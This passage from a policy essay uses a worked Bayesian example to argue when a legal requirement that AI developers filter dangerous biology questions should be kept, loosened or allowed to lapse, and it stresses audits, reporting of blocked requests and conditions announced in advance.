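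| Two such trials of current models rule out a rise of ten points | Loosen: filter only the most dangerous questions |
| An open-weight model gives equally useful help | Replace: spend the money on DNA screening and vaccines |
| Investigators confirm no serious attempt in three years, and audits show that the reporting system works | Loosen: the filtering requirement ends unless lawmakers renew it |

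The last row treats three years without a confirmed attempt as evidence that the danger is low. It refers to attempts because three years without an epidemic would be such weak evidence. Suppose lawmakers expect investigators to confirm an average of one serious attempt a year if the danger is high, and one every ten years if it is low. The chance of three years without one is then 5% if the danger is high and 74% if it is low. Lawmakers who began at even odds should then put the probability that the danger is high at only about 6%.

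That would change the decision. If high danger means 12,000 additional deaths a year and low danger means none, the expected number falls from 6,000 in 2027 to about 750 in 2030. The value of filters that prevent half of these deaths would fall from about $26 billion a year to a little over $3 billion. If a rule requiring the filters costs $10 billion a year, lawmakers should therefore keep it in 2027 and let it lapse in 2030.

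The audits matter because the calculation assumes that investigators find the attempts. If they found only one in five, the same lack of known attempts would leave a 37% probability that the danger is high, and the $10 billion rule would still be worth keeping. Filters could also account for some of that lack by deterring people before they do anything the police would notice. Developers should therefore report the serious requests they block, and lawmakers should review those figures before letting the rule expire.

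Lawmakers will sometimes need to change the conditions, since a test that is useful in 2027 may be too easy for the models of 2029. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to update a measure's threshold or replace the measure entirely. But lawmakers should announce the change and the reason for it before the results are in. Otherwise supporters of the rule can postpone the date whenever nothing happens, and opponents can dismiss each confirmed attempt as not serious enough to count.
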